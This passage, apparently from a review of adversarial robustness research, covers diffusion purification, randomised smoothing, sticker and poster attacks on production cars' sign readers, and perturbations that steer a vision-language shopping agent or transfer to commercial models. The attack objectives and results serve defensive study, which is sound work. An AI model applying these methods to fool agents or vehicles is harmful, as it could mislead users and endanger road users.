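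Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, explain why purification is vulnerable in principle. The usual argument for purification assumes that the denoiser always produces a natural picture of the right kind. But the denoiser is a neural network, and an attack that follows the gradient through it steers it into producing pictures that the classifier gets wrong. They also found errors in earlier attack code. In some of it, rounding probably caused the gradient calculation to run the denoiser at slightly different time steps from those used to purify the image.

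### Random draws and repeated attempts

DiffPure adds fresh noise every time it processes an image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that this randomness, rather than the removal of perturbations, provides most of the protection. It tests this by giving the attacker advance knowledge of the random elements. Consistent with this argument, when Nie and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random denoising steps with deterministic ones, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, though accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly.

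Measured robustness also depends on how many random draws a test uses and how it scores them. Suppose an attacked image fools the system in 20% of draws. A test with one draw will probably record a successful defence, and a majority vote over many draws will almost certainly return the right label. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the system at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warned in *DiffHammer* that testing a single draw understates this risk.

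When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed, robust accuracy dropped below 17.19%. Du and colleagues instead averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications, which makes its answer nearly stable. Averaging also raises some published accuracy figures. *DiffAttack* had reported lowering DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%, but Du and colleagues measured 61.57% when they ran the same attack and averaged over 50 purifications.

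The right number of attempts to assume depends on the product. A login system can block someone after a few failed attempts, whereas Kassis and colleagues note that spam and phishing filters often allow unlimited retries. An operator can reduce the risk from retries by purifying each image several times and taking a vote, but each additional run requires more computation.

A different attack by Kassis and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to about 0% even with a majority vote. It used smooth perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel. This figure is not comparable with the 42.75%, because the perturbations were limited differently. It does show that a denoiser can preserve a smooth perturbation as if it were part of the picture, much as JPEG preserves a uniform change in brightness. *TARO* (2026)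 also measured 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack. It reports that its own purifier held up substantially better, but so far the evidence comes from its developers.

### Running time

Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use. Nguyen and colleagues found that it took 4.13 seconds to purify one ImageNet image on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is about 21,000 images a day. Lee and Kim's more robust version, which purifies each image eight times with increasing noise, took 46.98 seconds per image, or about 1,800 images a day.

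NADD, a purifier proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, takes 1.08 seconds. It adds more noise than DiffPure and, during most of the denoising, pulls the picture towards a random point at a limited distance from the original. This point is meant to be close enough to preserve the subject but far enough away to remove the perturbation. NADD reached a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, which Nguyen and colleagues call a record for both purification and adversarial training. But the hardened Swin-B network described earlier had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on 1,000 ImageNet images at the same budget, so the record can hold only among smaller or older classifiers.

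### Purification in front of a shopping agent

These tests used classifiers that take small images of fixed size. Lin and colleagues purified images before passing them to an AI agent built on Qwen3-VL, which takes full-size pages and photographs. In the mock shop, the agent has to pick the requested product from five on a 960-by-540-pixel page, and the attacker alters the photo of one wrong product. The changes, of up to 64/255, are visible, but two annotators recognised the altered products at least as well as unaltered ones.

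The attacker knows the agent's model and prepares the photo to withstand simple filters, but not a purifier. With no defence, the most effective of these photos made the agent choose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages.

The main purifier in the study is a fast version of Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise to the regions that most strongly activate the agent's vision network and less to the rest. It runs the denoising network four times per draw instead of the original's 200. Lin and colleagues compared it with simple filters that did not reduce the agent's accuracy on ordinary pages, whereas the purifier reduced it by 3.0 points. Robust accuracy was 85.0% with purification (95% interval 76.7% to 92.5%) and 40.0% with the best of these filters (28.3% to 51.7%).

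The 45-point gap is too large to be explained by the small sample of 60 pages, and a second test confirmed it. On 273 new pages, with a wider set of attacks, the purifier kept 83.2% and the matched filters at most 44.0%. With another model, Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 78.3% and 28.3%. Stronger compression narrows the gap. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3%, but lost 7.5 points on ordinary pages.

Simple filters work well enough against some weaker attacks. Lin and colleagues also ran Seip and Hein's PRAC attack, which limits changes to 8/255, without adapting it to any filter. JPEG and blur kept accuracy at 95.0% to 96.7%, so purification could add little.

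Much of the purifier's design was unnecessary in this shop. When Lin and colleagues removed the component that decides where to add more noise, robust accuracy changed by less than the margin of error. SSNI, a purifier that estimates how much noise each image needs, had a robust accuracy of 56.7%, while a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean images by the same amount had 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly rose on attacked photos because a smooth perturbation looks like ordinary image content.

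### Small text

The diffusion model in these purifiers works on images of 256 by 256 pixels. The original Divide-and-Conquer software shrinks the input to that size, which discards fine detail. Lin and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy with TextVQA, a collection of questions about writing in photographs, such as the words on a sign. On 250 questions with no attack, the purifier with resizing lowered accuracy by 35.7 points, with an interval from 29.5 to 42.0. On another 1,000 questions, it lowered accuracy by 41.5 points.

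Cutting each full-size photograph into overlapping tiles, purifying each tile and rejoining them avoided most of the loss. The loss on clean images fell to 4.0 points (interval 0.5 to 7.6), or 5.9 points on the 1,000 new questions. However, this result required 20 purified copies of each photograph and a vote among the agent's answers. Averaging the scores of only four copies gave a loss of 10.8 points.

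Processing one copy took 1.41 seconds on an H100, so 20 copies take about 28 seconds unless they run in parallel on several processors. With the original 200 denoising steps, a single copy took 63.7 seconds. Protecting a web-shop page took only about four seconds, because the agent combined four copies at 1.05 seconds each. Even so, an agent that needs dozens of page views to finish an order would become noticeably slower.

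For text, the extra time did improve protection. Lin and colleagues attacked 126 photographs with changes of at most 8/255. The agent's accuracy was 22.8% without a defence, 57.1% with JPEG at quality 20, and 87.6% with the purifier.

Purifying only the unimportant parts of an image would not save any accuracy. Nearly all of the accuracy lost on clean images came from purifying the product photos and the text, which the agent needs to make its decision and the attacker needs to alter.

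### When the attacker prepares for the purifier

Lin and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the defence as well. The attack used exact gradients through every denoising step, so it avoided the mistake that had made DiffPure look more robust than it was. The table gives robust accuracy on the same 60 pages under the wider set of attacks, with 95% intervals in brackets. The purifier's random draws probably explain why the first figure is slightly above 85.0%.

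| Defence | Clean cost | Attacker unaware | Attacker informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
| Purifier, fixed noise level 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| Divide-and-Conquer, fast version | 3.0 points | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
| The same with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |

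The informed attack removed almost all of JPEG's protection but left much of the purifiers' protection intact. Lin and colleagues describe the purifiers' results as upper bounds, and one of their checks supports this. They ran the attack three times as long on 20 pages and added a restart, which lowered accuracy by another 15 points for the purifier with a fixed noise level but by only 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer.

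The test gives the attacker an advantage by letting it optimise the photo for the exact page that the agent will see, including the competing products, which a real seller would rarely know. But the unaware attacker is also weaker than a real one could be, because a seller could prepare for purifiers in general. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed perturbations through one diffusion purifier and tested them on eight other defences, including JPEG, simple filters, DiffPure and Divide-and-Conquer. With a budget of only 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

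All those defences protected the same classifier, which the attacker knew completely, so the result is weak evidence about closed products. But for a product built on an open model, keeping the choice of purifier secret may not help much. The 85.0% in the web shop could therefore fall if purifiers became common enough for attackers to expect them.

### Noise with a guarantee

Every robust accuracy so far could fall under a better attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies receives that label, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

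R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. With σ = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.9, it is 1.28, so R is about 0.32.

In the proof, a perturbation of length d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, all the copies with other labels lie beyond a flat boundary, and the cloud shifts directly towards that side. The share with the original label then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(v) is the share of a bell curve below v standard deviations. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.2 can lower the share from 90% to no less than 68%, and one of length 0.32 can lower it to no less than 50%. The bound holds for any classifier and any method of attack.

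The guarantee is far too small to cover the usual attack budget of 8/255 per colour value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.0314 × √150,528, or about 12.2, which is 38 times R. Changing every value by one brightness level gives a length of 1.5, so the guarantee covers equal changes of only about a fifth of a level. It is more useful against concentrated changes, since it covers a change of about 80 levels to a single colour value.

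Increasing σ does not solve the problem. With p still at 0.9, covering a length of 12.2 would require noise with a standard deviation of 9.5, many times the full range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything in the resulting image. Increasing p helps only slightly, because the system has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. Even if 100,000 copies all received the same label, the system could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives an R of 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

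The same formula shows why DiffPure's noise guarantees nothing against perturbations of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation was ten times as strong as the noise in the same direction. A guarantee would require Φ⁻¹(p) to exceed 10, meaning the classifier could make fewer than one error in 10²² noisy copies.

Ordinary classifiers do poorly on noisy images, so several recent systems use a diffusion model to denoise each noisy copy of an image before classifying it. This combines purification with a guarantee but multiplies the computing time. Nguyen and colleagues measured 1.08 seconds for one image, and at that rate 1,000 copies would take 18 minutes on one processor. A denoiser that needs only one step would be much faster. Kassis and colleagues call these certification procedures computationally prohibitive and note that many perturbations too large for the guarantee to cover are still imperceptible.

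The guarantee also concerns only whether the label changes. If the system labels the original image wrongly, smoothing may certify the wrong label.

### Adversarial training as the alternative

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. Attacking the network throughout training takes a lot of compute, but the finished network runs at its normal speed and uses no random draws. An attacker can also compute its gradient directly, so the network is easier to test than a purifier.

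CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which reproduces part of the RobustBench ranking, lists 71.1% robust accuracy for its best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. That network dates from 2023, so adversarial training can now achieve at least this accuracy. The figure is close to the one originally claimed for DiffPure and far above the 42.75% DiffPure retained when attacked with exact gradients.

The classifiers behind those two figures differ in size, but Lee and Kim also compared the methods on networks of the same size. Under projected gradient descent at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network kept 66.01% accuracy, compared with 55.82% for their own purifier and 46.84% for DiffPure. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure almost matched the best of three adversarially trained networks, with 38.71% against 39.11%. But this attack used only 20 steps and approximate gradients. Du and colleagues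 later used 50 steps with exact gradients and measured 22% for DiffPure with the same type of classifier.

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of perturbation used in training, a weakness that purification was meant to avoid. Nie and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Its accuracy was 49.0% under that attack, 19.2% when the limit applied to the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, and 4.8% when the attacker slightly bent the image. DiffPure's accuracy was between 55.0% and 70.9% under all three. Nie and colleagues obtained the DiffPure figures with the adjoint method, so the size of its advantage is doubtful, but this doesn't cast doubt on the trained network's weakness.

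Nie and colleagues reported that adding diffusion purification to an adversarially trained network improved robustness, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they attacked with better gradients. One such network's robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% behind a purifier with a noise level of 0.1, and to 52.97% at a level of 0.2. A second lost one to four points. An operator with an adversarially trained model should therefore test the combination before deploying it. Operators who use a closed model through its provider cannot retrain it, so their options are to process the image or limit what the model's answer can trigger.

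## Traffic signs and driver-assistance systems

Many new cars use a camera behind the windscreen to detect road signs and show the driver the speed limit or a stop sign ahead. An outsider can physically attack these systems, for example by putting a sticker on a sign or a poster beside the road. Such attacks have fooled image models in many tests, but attempts to hide real signs from production cars have mostly failed. A recent attack that fakes signs, however, worked almost every time on two production cars.

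### What the pattern has to survive

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a camera and fooling the model. A digital attack skips the middle two, where most of the damage to the pattern happens. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists three obstacles besides changing distance, angle and light: printers cannot reproduce every colour, a camera sensor may not register very faint changes, and the attacker cannot use the background, which looks different from every position.

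Attackers therefore use large, visible patterns and optimise them over many views at once. The method of Eykholt and colleagues, called RP₂, looks for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + averageᵢ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*).

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the pattern small. The second term, the non-printability score, multiplies together each pattern colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce, so a printable colour adds nothing. The third term is the model's loss for the wrong label y* that the attacker wants, averaged over images xᵢ of the sign under different conditions. Tᵢ moves and tilts the pattern to match the sign in each image. The same method defeats random preprocessing, but there the average is over random filters instead of viewpoint and light.

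Eykholt and colleagues chose where to put the stickers by first letting the attack alter the whole sign, under a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then put the mask over those places and shaped it like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing and ignoring.

### The dispute of 2017

It was unclear whether any pattern could work from a moving car, and Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that existing ones did not. The two groups ran rather different experiments.

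| | Lu and colleagues | Eykholt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | YOLO, a detector that finds objects in a whole scene | Two classifiers that label a sign already cropped from the scene |
| Views the attack prepared for | One image per sign | Many distances, angles and lighting conditions |
| Change to the sign | Up to 51/255 per pixel | Black and white stickers |
| Result from a moving car | One altered sign misread, in two frames | Stop sign read as a 45 mph limit in 84.8% of frames |

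Lu and colleagues also printed 100 stop signs on office paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by a repeated-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. The attack had stopped working at that distance, but YOLO was already missing most unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further. They concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only within a narrow range of distances, and that a simple majority vote over recent frames would correct the error.

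In one contrary result, Lu and colleagues computed a second set of patterns on a traffic-sign classifier and found that the one-step version became more effective with distance. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 7% of those signs, compared with 30% of the unaltered ones. They attributed this to the coarser patterns, which remained visible from further away. With 30 signs, that is about two detections against nine, so the evidence is weak. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if no one could construct a pattern that works from most viewpoints, but they left open whether someone could.

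Eykholt and colleagues tested whether stickers on a stop sign could fool classifiers. The best sticker design produced the wrong label from all 15 test positions, which were between 5 and 40 feet away, but sometimes by a small margin. At 5 feet and an angle of 45 degrees, the classifier was 37% confident in the speed limit label and 31% confident in the stop sign label. A second design, which spelled out words like ordinary graffiti, worked from only 10 of the 15 positions, and all five failures were at 10 feet or closer. The researchers cropped each sign out of the picture by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the classifiers returned the intended wrong label in 70% and 60% of cases, but still returned some wrong label at least 90% of the time.

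A car has to find a sign before it can label it, and Lu's group replied on this point in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the reply showed that leading detectors still recognised the stickered signs. Two months later, three of the four researchers who had seen no need to worry, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, fooled two standard detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). Their attacks, which included physical objects, needed large perturbations. Both sides were right about what they had tested, since patterns computed for a single view fade as the car moves, but patterns computed for many views can persist.

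### Filters against visible patterns

A pattern on a sign loses much of its detail when the camera is farther away. If a camera records 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a stop sign 76 cm wide spans about 130 pixels at 10 metres and 33 at 40 metres. A 10 cm sticker spans about 17 pixels at 10 metres and 4 at 40 metres. A pattern that works at both distances therefore still works after a fourfold reduction in size, which removes more detail than a slight blur would.

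Ordinary filters do little against the remaining attacks. A white sticker on a red sign brightens whole blocks of pixels evenly, a change that JPEG preserves, and a sticker 17 pixels wide is far too large for a small median filter to remove. To survive filtering, a pattern has to be coarse as well as visible; strong JPEG compression stopped the visible patch in *DRIFT*.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed DiffSign, a method for making posters that look like graffiti or advertising but that detectors mistake for traffic signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, they tested five preprocessing filters against it with a YOLO v5 detector: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, added noise, a median filter and non-local means, which averages similar patches of an image. Bit-depth reduction did not help. The other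 four stopped some of the attacks, but only when applied at high strength, and Ma and colleagues judged none of them fit for use in a car.

They also tried three defences designed specifically to find and remove adversarial patches.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Genuine signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | not reported |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

In a simulation without any defence, the fake stop signs had fooled the same detector 82.2% of the time, so NAPGuard seems to have had no effect. NutNet nearly halved the attack's success rate, but a car using it would miss 24 of every 25 real signs. Real traffic signs are bold, compact, brightly coloured patterns, so a tool that searches for such patterns has trouble telling them from fakes. A fourth defence, ContraNet, checks whether the picture's content matches the detector's answer. It caught the fakes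 without text but missed those with text, including text that people could not read.

### Hiding signs from four production cars

Until recently, almost all of this research used models that anyone can download. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested printed attacks on four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They do not identify the cars but say that all four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

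Wang and colleagues tested attacks meant to hide a sign. They chose the three methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: a version of RP₂ adapted to detectors, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original developers. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Of the four cars, one could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs, and one could read both, which gave five functions to attack. With three methods and two surrogate models, there were six patterns for each function, or 30 combinations in total.

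They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons on the empty roof of a parking structure. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed every unaltered sign.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
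| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the car that could read both types of sign, and both worked in all three runs. The attacks' ranking in the original papers did not predict these results. One success came from the attack with the worst record on other models. The attack with the best record, which had previously fooled an unnamed production car, never worked.

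The 6.67% is an average over combinations that Wang and colleagues chose, so it does not estimate the danger to any particular driver. Two of the six stop-sign patterns worked reliably on the vulnerable car. An attacker targeting that model could buy or rent one, try patterns until one worked, and then expect that pattern to work on other cars of the same model with the same software. Random attacks on passing traffic would succeed much less often.

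Three runs per combination are also too few to estimate success rates precisely, since three failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues argue that the complete lack of variation makes further runs unlikely to change much, but three identical results are common even when the true rate is far from 0% or 100%. The combined evidence is stronger, since 28 combinations produced no successes in 84 runs. The team stopped at three runs because testing one car already took over two hours, and the daylight would have changed completely over 30 runs per pattern.

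Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by all five candidate brands, although they tested one model each from four of them. The estimate holds only if each brand uses much the same system in all its models.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues noticed during their tests that some cars kept a sign in memory after it had gone out of view. To check, they parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars acted on the missing sign every time. The fourth, which detected only stop signs, never did. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these three cars apparently stored the sign's position until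 they had passed it.

It makes sense for a car to remember a sign, because a new speed limit applies from the sign onwards. All three cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only once they were level with the sign. Because a single reading is enough for the car to remember a sign, an attack that hides a real sign must work at every moment when the car could register it, while an attack that fakes a sign has to work only once.

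Wang and colleagues put this into two formulas. Let d be the distance from which the car normally detects the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to memorise a sign. The car then has n = d/(v·t) chances. Testers usually divide the approach into k stretches and measure the attack's success aᵢ in each. The estimated success rates for the whole approach are

hiding: ∏ᵢ aᵢ^(n/k)

faking: 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^(n/k).

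If the attack succeeds with the same probability a at every moment, these reduce to aⁿ and 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. If a car travelling at 30 mph detects a sign from 30 metres away and needs 0.2 seconds to memorise it, n is about 11. The table uses n = 10.

| Success at each moment | Sign hidden for the whole approach | Fake sign registered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
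| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

The formulas treat the moments as independent, but the camera sees the same sticker in the same light throughout, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If the moments were perfectly linked, hiding and faking would both succeed with probability a. Real cases lie between these extremes but can be far from independent. The two patterns that hid a stop sign in every run did so for the roughly 22 seconds a car takes to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph. At 30 mph, a car would cover that distance in under four seconds and have fewer chances to detect the sign, so the test may understate how often hiding would succeed in traffic.

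An attack that succeeds on average across frames can still fail for a stretch of them. Wang and colleagues remeasured the three hiding attacks on the models the attacks were computed for, then applied the formula at speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second.

| Attack | Average over frames | Weakest stretch of the approach | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
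| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

Against six other models, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% when measured frame by frame and 12.6% when memory was taken into account, which is much closer to the 6.67% on the cars. Wang and colleagues conclude that memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on the cars. Their car results fit this explanation poorly, because none of the six patterns worked on the one car without memory, and both successes were against a function with memory. Differences between the commercial models and the surrogates may well matter more, but outsiders cannot check this because the cars' software is closed.

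Wang and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic applies to defences. Suppose a filter lowers an attack's success rate at each moment from 90% to 70%. Over ten independent moments, the chance of hiding a sign every time falls from 35% to 3%. The chance of faking a sign at least once stays close to 100%, and would still be 65% if the filter lowered the success rate at each moment to 10%. A mediocre filter could therefore be useful against attacks that hide signs but nearly useless against attacks that fake them.

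An attack can also make a system read one sign as another, as the original stickers did. If the car replaces earlier readings with later ones, an attacker targeting a speed limit has to succeed in the last stretch before the sign. Otherwise, the car uses only the first reading. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

### Faking signs on two production cars

Ma and colleagues used DiffSign for the easier task. A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a description, such as a sign with a ghost painted on it. The software adjusts the model's inputs until a detector detects the target sign in the picture. A second objective keeps the picture faithful to the ghost part of the description. Without it, the model often printed the word "STOP", which would have let people recognise the sign. Generating one attack took 27 minutes on a single data-centre graphics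 processor.

In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign images showed a real traffic sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Forty-one percent thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. Most people would therefore take the image for a strange poster, even though the detector identifies it as a traffic sign.

Ma and colleagues printed the pictures 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The detector reported the target sign in 83.3% of frames, averaged over sign types, angles and lighting. The rate was lowest for fake stop signs at night, at 47.8%. Even at that rate, the simplified formula gives a 96% chance of at least one detection in five independent moments.

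They then drove two production cars past the posters, ten times for each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. The false sign was a 5 km/h speed limit for one car and "Children Crossing" for the other. The posters stood directly ahead or off to the side. After each pass, the drivers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign in 97% of runs.

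That result fits the asymmetry, since a fake sign has to fool a car that remembers signs only once per pass. But DiffSign is also better at fooling unfamiliar models. In a simulation with eight detectors, its fake stop signs succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's. Ma and colleagues did not test the same cars with an older fake sign or try to hide a real sign from them, so their test can't show whether the result is due to faking being easier than hiding or to DiffSign being a better attack. Wang and colleagues offer some support for the first explanation. When they applied their formulas to SIB's two versions on unfamiliar models, they calculated success rates of 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

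Ma and colleagues do not state the number of scenarios, but 29 successes in 30 runs would give 97%, and would be compatible with a true rate anywhere above about 83%. That range covers only chance variation between repeated passes. The runs shared the same cars, weather and time of day, so they provide little evidence about other models, rain or darkness. The test showed that two cars reliably displayed false information from a poster, but it did not involve any braking.

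### Repeated patterns and the distance to an obstacle

A car can also misjudge distance. Stereo vision uses two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, and a larger shift means a closer object. Stripes and checkerboards make this matching ambiguous because their parts look alike. *DepthVanish* (2025) uses C(x, s) for the mismatch when pixel x is matched at shift s. If a pattern repeats every p pixels, then C(x, s) ≈ C(x, s + p) ≈ C(x, s + 2p), so the software can't reliably tell the true match from the others.

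For example, suppose two cameras are half a metre apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The distance in metres is 500 divided by the shift in pixels, so a car 10 metres ahead shifts by 50 pixels. If the car's rear has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 40 and 60 match equally well, and the software may place the car at 12.5 or 8.3 metres.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test of this weakness that Sara Rampazzi led with two Japanese universities, using a real vehicle. When the researchers projected a checkerboard onto the back of a car, an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.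 Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker.

The university's account, from September 2026, gives no success rates, speeds or distances, so it is evidence that the problem exists but not of how often it occurs. According to the account, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *DepthVanish* found that just repeating a pattern inside a patch did not work. A model estimated that such a patch was 7.1 metres away when the true distance was 7. Both findings can be true if the pattern's design and position matter, but they suggest that not every striped van will confuse a driver-assistance system.

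Blurring or compressing the image would not help much, because broad stripes survive both and the scene itself is ambiguous. Rampazzi's team changed the matching step instead. For conventional algorithms, they added a check that recognises repeating patterns and prevents wrong matches. They also altered AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and on a vehicle at a closed test site.

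Other attacks alter the camera or the obstacle's whole surface. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratched glass cover over only one lens of a commercial stereo camera changed the camera's distance estimate. The paper also tested preprocessing against scratched covers. Two glare-removal programs left roughly 30–45% of the daytime error, and one of them also erased real headlights. A standard contrast filter slightly increased the remaining error at night. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an object's entire surface with optimised camouflage and reported that a full driving system then missed obstacles and planned faulty routes.

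### From a wrong reading to an injury

In a car that only displays signs, hiding a stop sign from the system matters only if the driver relies on the display. The driver can still read the sign, since stickers that made it illegible to people would be ordinary vandalism rather than an adversarial attack. Even a driver who overlooks it and crosses the junction will usually not crash, because most of the time no other vehicle is coming. A self-driving car that misses the sign would still sense cross traffic and brake, as Ismail (2026) notes in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*. This protection depends on how early the car can see the other vehicle, and a building at the corner could leave little time.

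Maps could provide another check, but Wang and colleagues found little evidence that carmakers use them this way. Of 13 leading brands whose cars read signs with a camera, 12 mention no other source on their websites or in their manuals. Map data could not have helped the cars in the test, which took place on the roof of a parking structure, where no map lists a stop sign. A hiding attack that succeeded there might therefore fail at a real junction if the car's map includes the stop sign.

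A false sign can hurt someone only if it changes the car's speed. Few drivers would obey a 5 km/h limit on a motorway, so the danger arises mainly in cars that adjust their speed automatically. Ma and colleagues tested this effect in a driving simulator. Over ten runs with different starting positions, the simulated car always stopped for DiffSign's fake stop sign but never for SIB's. Although a single detection is enough to store a false sign in memory, the detector recognised SIB's sign only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision.

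Software can track detected objects from frame to frame and ignore brief detections, so that the car doesn't brake for them. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that such tracking made attacks harder, although carefully designed ones still succeeded. Waiting for several consistent frames also makes the car brake later for real obstacles.

Distance errors have the fewest safeguards to keep them from causing harm. Emergency braking is meant for situations in which the driver reacts too slowly, so it has to work without the driver's confirmation. In the Florida scenario, a radar or laser sensor that measured the true distance might prevent the braking, if the car has one and its software gives it more weight than the cameras. Otherwise the car brakes hard for no reason, and whether anyone is hurt depends on how closely the next vehicle is following.

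## Commercial models that read images, and robots that act on them

A vision-language model can describe almost any picture and answer questions about it, whereas a car's sign reader only chooses from a short list of signs. As part of an AI agent or a robot, the model can also decide what to do next. The best-known commercial models are closed, but this has not protected them. In tests from 2026, perturbations computed entirely on open models made commercial ones describe the wrong picture more than half the time, and common filters stopped fewer than half of these attacks.

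### Why attacks computed on open encoders transfer

Most vision-language models use an encoder to turn an image into lists of numbers called features, which the language model processes together with the user's text. A good encoder gives similar features to pictures with similar content, so the features of two dog photographs are closer to each other than to those of a bus photograph. Developers have published many such encoders. The best known is CLIP, which was trained to give a photograph and its caption similar features.

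The attacker chooses an ordinary picture x, a target picture x* with different content, and several open encoders E₁ to E_M. The attack then searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

Σₘ [1 − cos(Eₘ(x + δ), Eₘ(x*))], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. If x shows a dog and x* a bus, a person still sees the dog in the perturbed image, but the image's features resemble those of the bus. A closed model will then tend to describe a bus if its encoder arranges pictures in much the same way. Attacking several encoders at once helps, because a perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to rely on a quirk of one.

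Outsiders cannot inspect the features of a closed model, but they can compare those of open ones. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the DiffPure group) compared two CLIP encoders and two open vision-language models using 1,000 captioned photographs. They measured how closely the similarities between pictures in one model's features matched those in another's. The match extended across the last several layers of the encoders, and for some pairs of models it was closer just before the final layer than at it. Their attack, O-Attack, therefore matches features in several late layers, whereas earlier attacks used only the last.

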